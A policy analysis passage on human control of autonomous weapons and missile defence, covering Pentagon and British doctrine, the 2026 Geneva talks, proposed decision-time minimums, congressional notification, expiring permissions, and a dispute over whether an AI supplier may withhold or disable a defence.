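The deadline was in early September. No new text appears to have become public by early December, though one may exist. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, revealed that the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its targeting doctrine in April. In a new chapter, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

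A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is hard to reconcile with Phalanx, unless the official meant only systems that use machine learning.

Just Security recommends that the update clarify the definitions without replacing them. It also points out that in a large missile-defence network, the software that matches interceptors to missiles may select the targets, while each interceptor only flies where the network sends it. Reviewers applying a directive about "weapon systems" could examine every interceptor and miss the software that selects the targets.

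### British policy

British governments used to promise that a person would always be in or on the loop for life-or-death decisions, the position that Whetham and Payne challenged. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy that requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react.

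This is more explicit than the American text because it counts a planner's settings as a form of human control. But it does not specify whose involvement is appropriate. The policy would seem to be met whether the human involved is a lieutenant who enters a speed limit or a minister who approves the risk to airliners. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

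Relaxing the expectation that a person selects each target would change little for ship defence, where the 2022 policy already allows a machine to fire before a person decides. It would matter much more for attacks and for weapons that both defend and attack, such as a drone that protects a convoy by hunting for launchers. The hypersonic missile is a poor argument for such a change, because a person usually has time to choose whether to strike a launcher on land.

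### The talks in Geneva

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block a new rule.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts will instead spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had agreed on possible elements of an instrument before the conference.

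Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Opponents of a treaty have usually argued that the existing law of armed conflict is enough.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, pointing to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. Some of those states may be content with a non-binding one.

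Most automatic missile defences would probably still be allowed under the treaty that campaigners want. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons that target people directly and weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has a similar position, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). But since 2021 the Red Cross has also suggested limits on the duration, area and scale of use, and a limit on duration would stop a navy from leaving a missile defence system on automatic indefinitely.

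Such a limit does not delay a response unless it expires during an engagement. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because foreign inspectors cannot tell from outside a ship whether its gun is in automatic mode or how long it has been in that mode. The states with the most of these weapons could also decline to join a treaty. If they did join, the treaty would bind each state as a whole and might let it decide whether a minister, an admiral or a software engineer sets the limits.

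### A minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asked Congress to write into law the five-second minimum described earlier. Operational commanders could waive it if the mission required it, and Congress would be notified of any waiver. Time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

ARI describes the five seconds as a bare minimum that would be useless without training and a display showing the reasons for a recommendation. Its better argument is that a legal minimum would shift the burden of proof from critics who want to keep a human in the decision to those who want to remove one.

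The delay could leave a ship with time for only one shot. In the earlier example of a fast missile, a ship that fires as soon as tracking ends has time for two. If it waits five seconds, its first interceptor meets the missile about 8 km away, and a second would meet it at about 4 km, inside the 5 km line. If each shot works 80% of the time, the delay raises the missile's chance of getting through from 4% to 20%.

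The exemption avoids this drawback, but it also means the proposal would leave most of the weapons discussed here unchanged. The proposal would probably not have prevented the earlier accidents either. The captain of Vincennes had almost four minutes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute according to the RAF board and under ten seconds according to ARI, and both times exceed the minimum. The exemption would cover the later Patriot launch, which was a response to a supposed ballistic missile.

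A better rule than exempting whole systems from human authorisation would be to exempt an engagement only when too little time remains for a person to decide. The same gun may have two seconds to fire at one target and plenty of time for another. A drone flying at 100 knots takes about 97 seconds to cover 5 km, so a crew could take five seconds to check whose it is. The ship's software already estimates when a target will arrive, so it could wait for a person whenever there was enough time.

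Either version would return some release decisions to operators, but planners would still write the rule that distinguishes time-critical attacks from others. Political leaders would not gain a larger role, except that legislators would learn about waivers.

### Telling Congress

In urgent cases the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. Under U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the defense secretary must already tell the defence committees within 30 days which weapon the waiver covers, why it was necessary and how long it should last. This duty also applies under any successor to Directive 3000.09, so the update ordered in June cannot end it.

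Notifying legislators afterwards does not delay the defence, but they cannot object before a crew uses the weapon. A short war could also be over within 30 days.

The larger gap is that the duty to report waivers of senior review does not cover exempt weapons. If officials decide that a new weapon is for local defence, it needs no senior review and therefore no waiver. The reporting duty even gives them a small reason to interpret the exemption broadly. Congress could close much of this gap by asking for the written findings that the directive already requires when officials rely on the exemption. It would then learn which weapons planners regard as local defence, without receiving a report each time a captain activated one.

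### Expiry dates

When a permission expires, someone has to look at it again. Japan's destruction orders expire, and the Pentagon's September memo on counter-drone equipment allows time-limited approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

How much an expiry date helps depends on how quickly assumptions go out of date. Suppose that an assumption fails at random at an average rate of h per day, that a permission lasts T days, and that every renewal catches the failure and corrects it. The share of time that the ship spends relying on a false assumption is

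1 − (1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT).

If the assumption fails once every 100 days on average, a ship with a 60-day permission relies on a false assumption about 25% of the time. A seven-day permission reduces this to about 3%, and a daily check to about 0.5%.

The formula assumes that every renewal catches the failure, but a minister who had to renew permissions for 100 ships every week would sign about 5,200 a year and would soon stop reading them. It makes more sense for the minister to sign a permission for two months, on condition that a named officer confirms each day that the airspace is still closed. If nobody confirms it, the system returns to requiring approval for each shot.

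That fallback can also slow the response, because a crew that forgets the daily check may face a fast missile with the system in the wrong mode. An early warning, like the one from the timer suggested above, would make this unlikely.

### Telling the minister

A brief to the minister could state the few assumptions on which safe automatic fire depends, who would notice if one failed, and how many mistaken shots the staff expect. This would alter the division of responsibility more than any of the other changes. A minister who has read that the settings assume closed airspace can refuse that risk or ask for a different rule, and accepts the risk by approving the settings.

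Requiring planners to list their assumptions might delay the permission by a day or two, but not the response. The best argument against the requirement is that planners could use it to protect themselves. They could list 60 assumptions, hide the important one on page nine, and say afterwards that the minister had known. Limiting the list to one page would help, as would making planners rank the assumptions by how many people could die if each proved false.

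Senior officials who review other autonomous weapons are already asked to examine risks to things that are not targets. If a shorter version of this review were extended to defensive systems that are now exempt, a political appointee would consider those risks during development. A brief would still be needed before each deployment, because the people who approve a gun cannot know which airspace will be closed ten years later.

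### Rehearsal and recorded reasons

The directive requires realistic testing of weapons and training for operators and commanders, but it does not require rehearsal for the politicians who authorise their use. Devitt's slowed-down simulations would partly fill this gap. Rehearsal may also save time. On 11 September 2001, officers who received the order to engage hijacked airliners did not know how pilots should carry it out.

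A rehearsal can test only the situations its writers thought of, and planners who did not expect airliners to return will not write an exercise in which they do, so people from outside the planning staff should write some of the scenarios. Ministers will also be tempted to send a deputy, which helps only if the deputy is the person who would sign.

An easier measure would be for an officer who orders automatic mode to record the threat, the expected traffic and the condition for switching back. This takes a minute or two, and in an attack the officer could give the order first and record the reasons afterwards. The weakness is that people copy the last entry. But even a copied sentence about closed airspace gives the next officer something to check, and it gives an inquiry evidence of what the captain believed when taking the precautions that Article 57 requires.

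The Pentagon's counter-drone memo requires signed reasons only for refusals. Requiring written reasons for approvals too would correct this bias. Under the memo, anyone who has waited 30 days for an answer must also notify the secretary's office. Its more promising idea is to give every hurdle in the approval process a named owner and a deadline. Planners could likewise assign each of their assumptions to a person who must report when it stops being true.

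### Whether a supplier may withhold a defence

Suppliers also shape what an automatic defence can do. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a dispute over issues including Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

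The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about whether missile defence was ever in dispute. A defence official quoted by the Washington Post said the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that officials could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had already agreed to allow the use of Claude for missile defence.

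If the official is right, a company would have had something close to release authority during an attack, and calling it would have used up minutes that a president might need. By Anthropic's account, the dispute was about other weapons, in which case it has little bearing on defence.

NSPM-11 addresses part of the problem by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

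A supplier's right to switch off a missile defence while a crew is relying on it is hard to justify. Refusing to sell a function is easier to justify, because the armed forces then know about the gap and can look for another supplier. A supplier that doubts its own product may also be the only party that knows where it fails, and the threat of losing a contract gives it a reason to keep quiet.

The ban on unapproved changes could also delay repairs. Suppose the supplier discovered that the frigate's classifier mistook descending airliners for missiles. The navy would be right to test the correction before installing it, because a hurried change might let real missiles through. Until the tests were finished, the captain would need to know about the fault and be free to leave automatic mode off.
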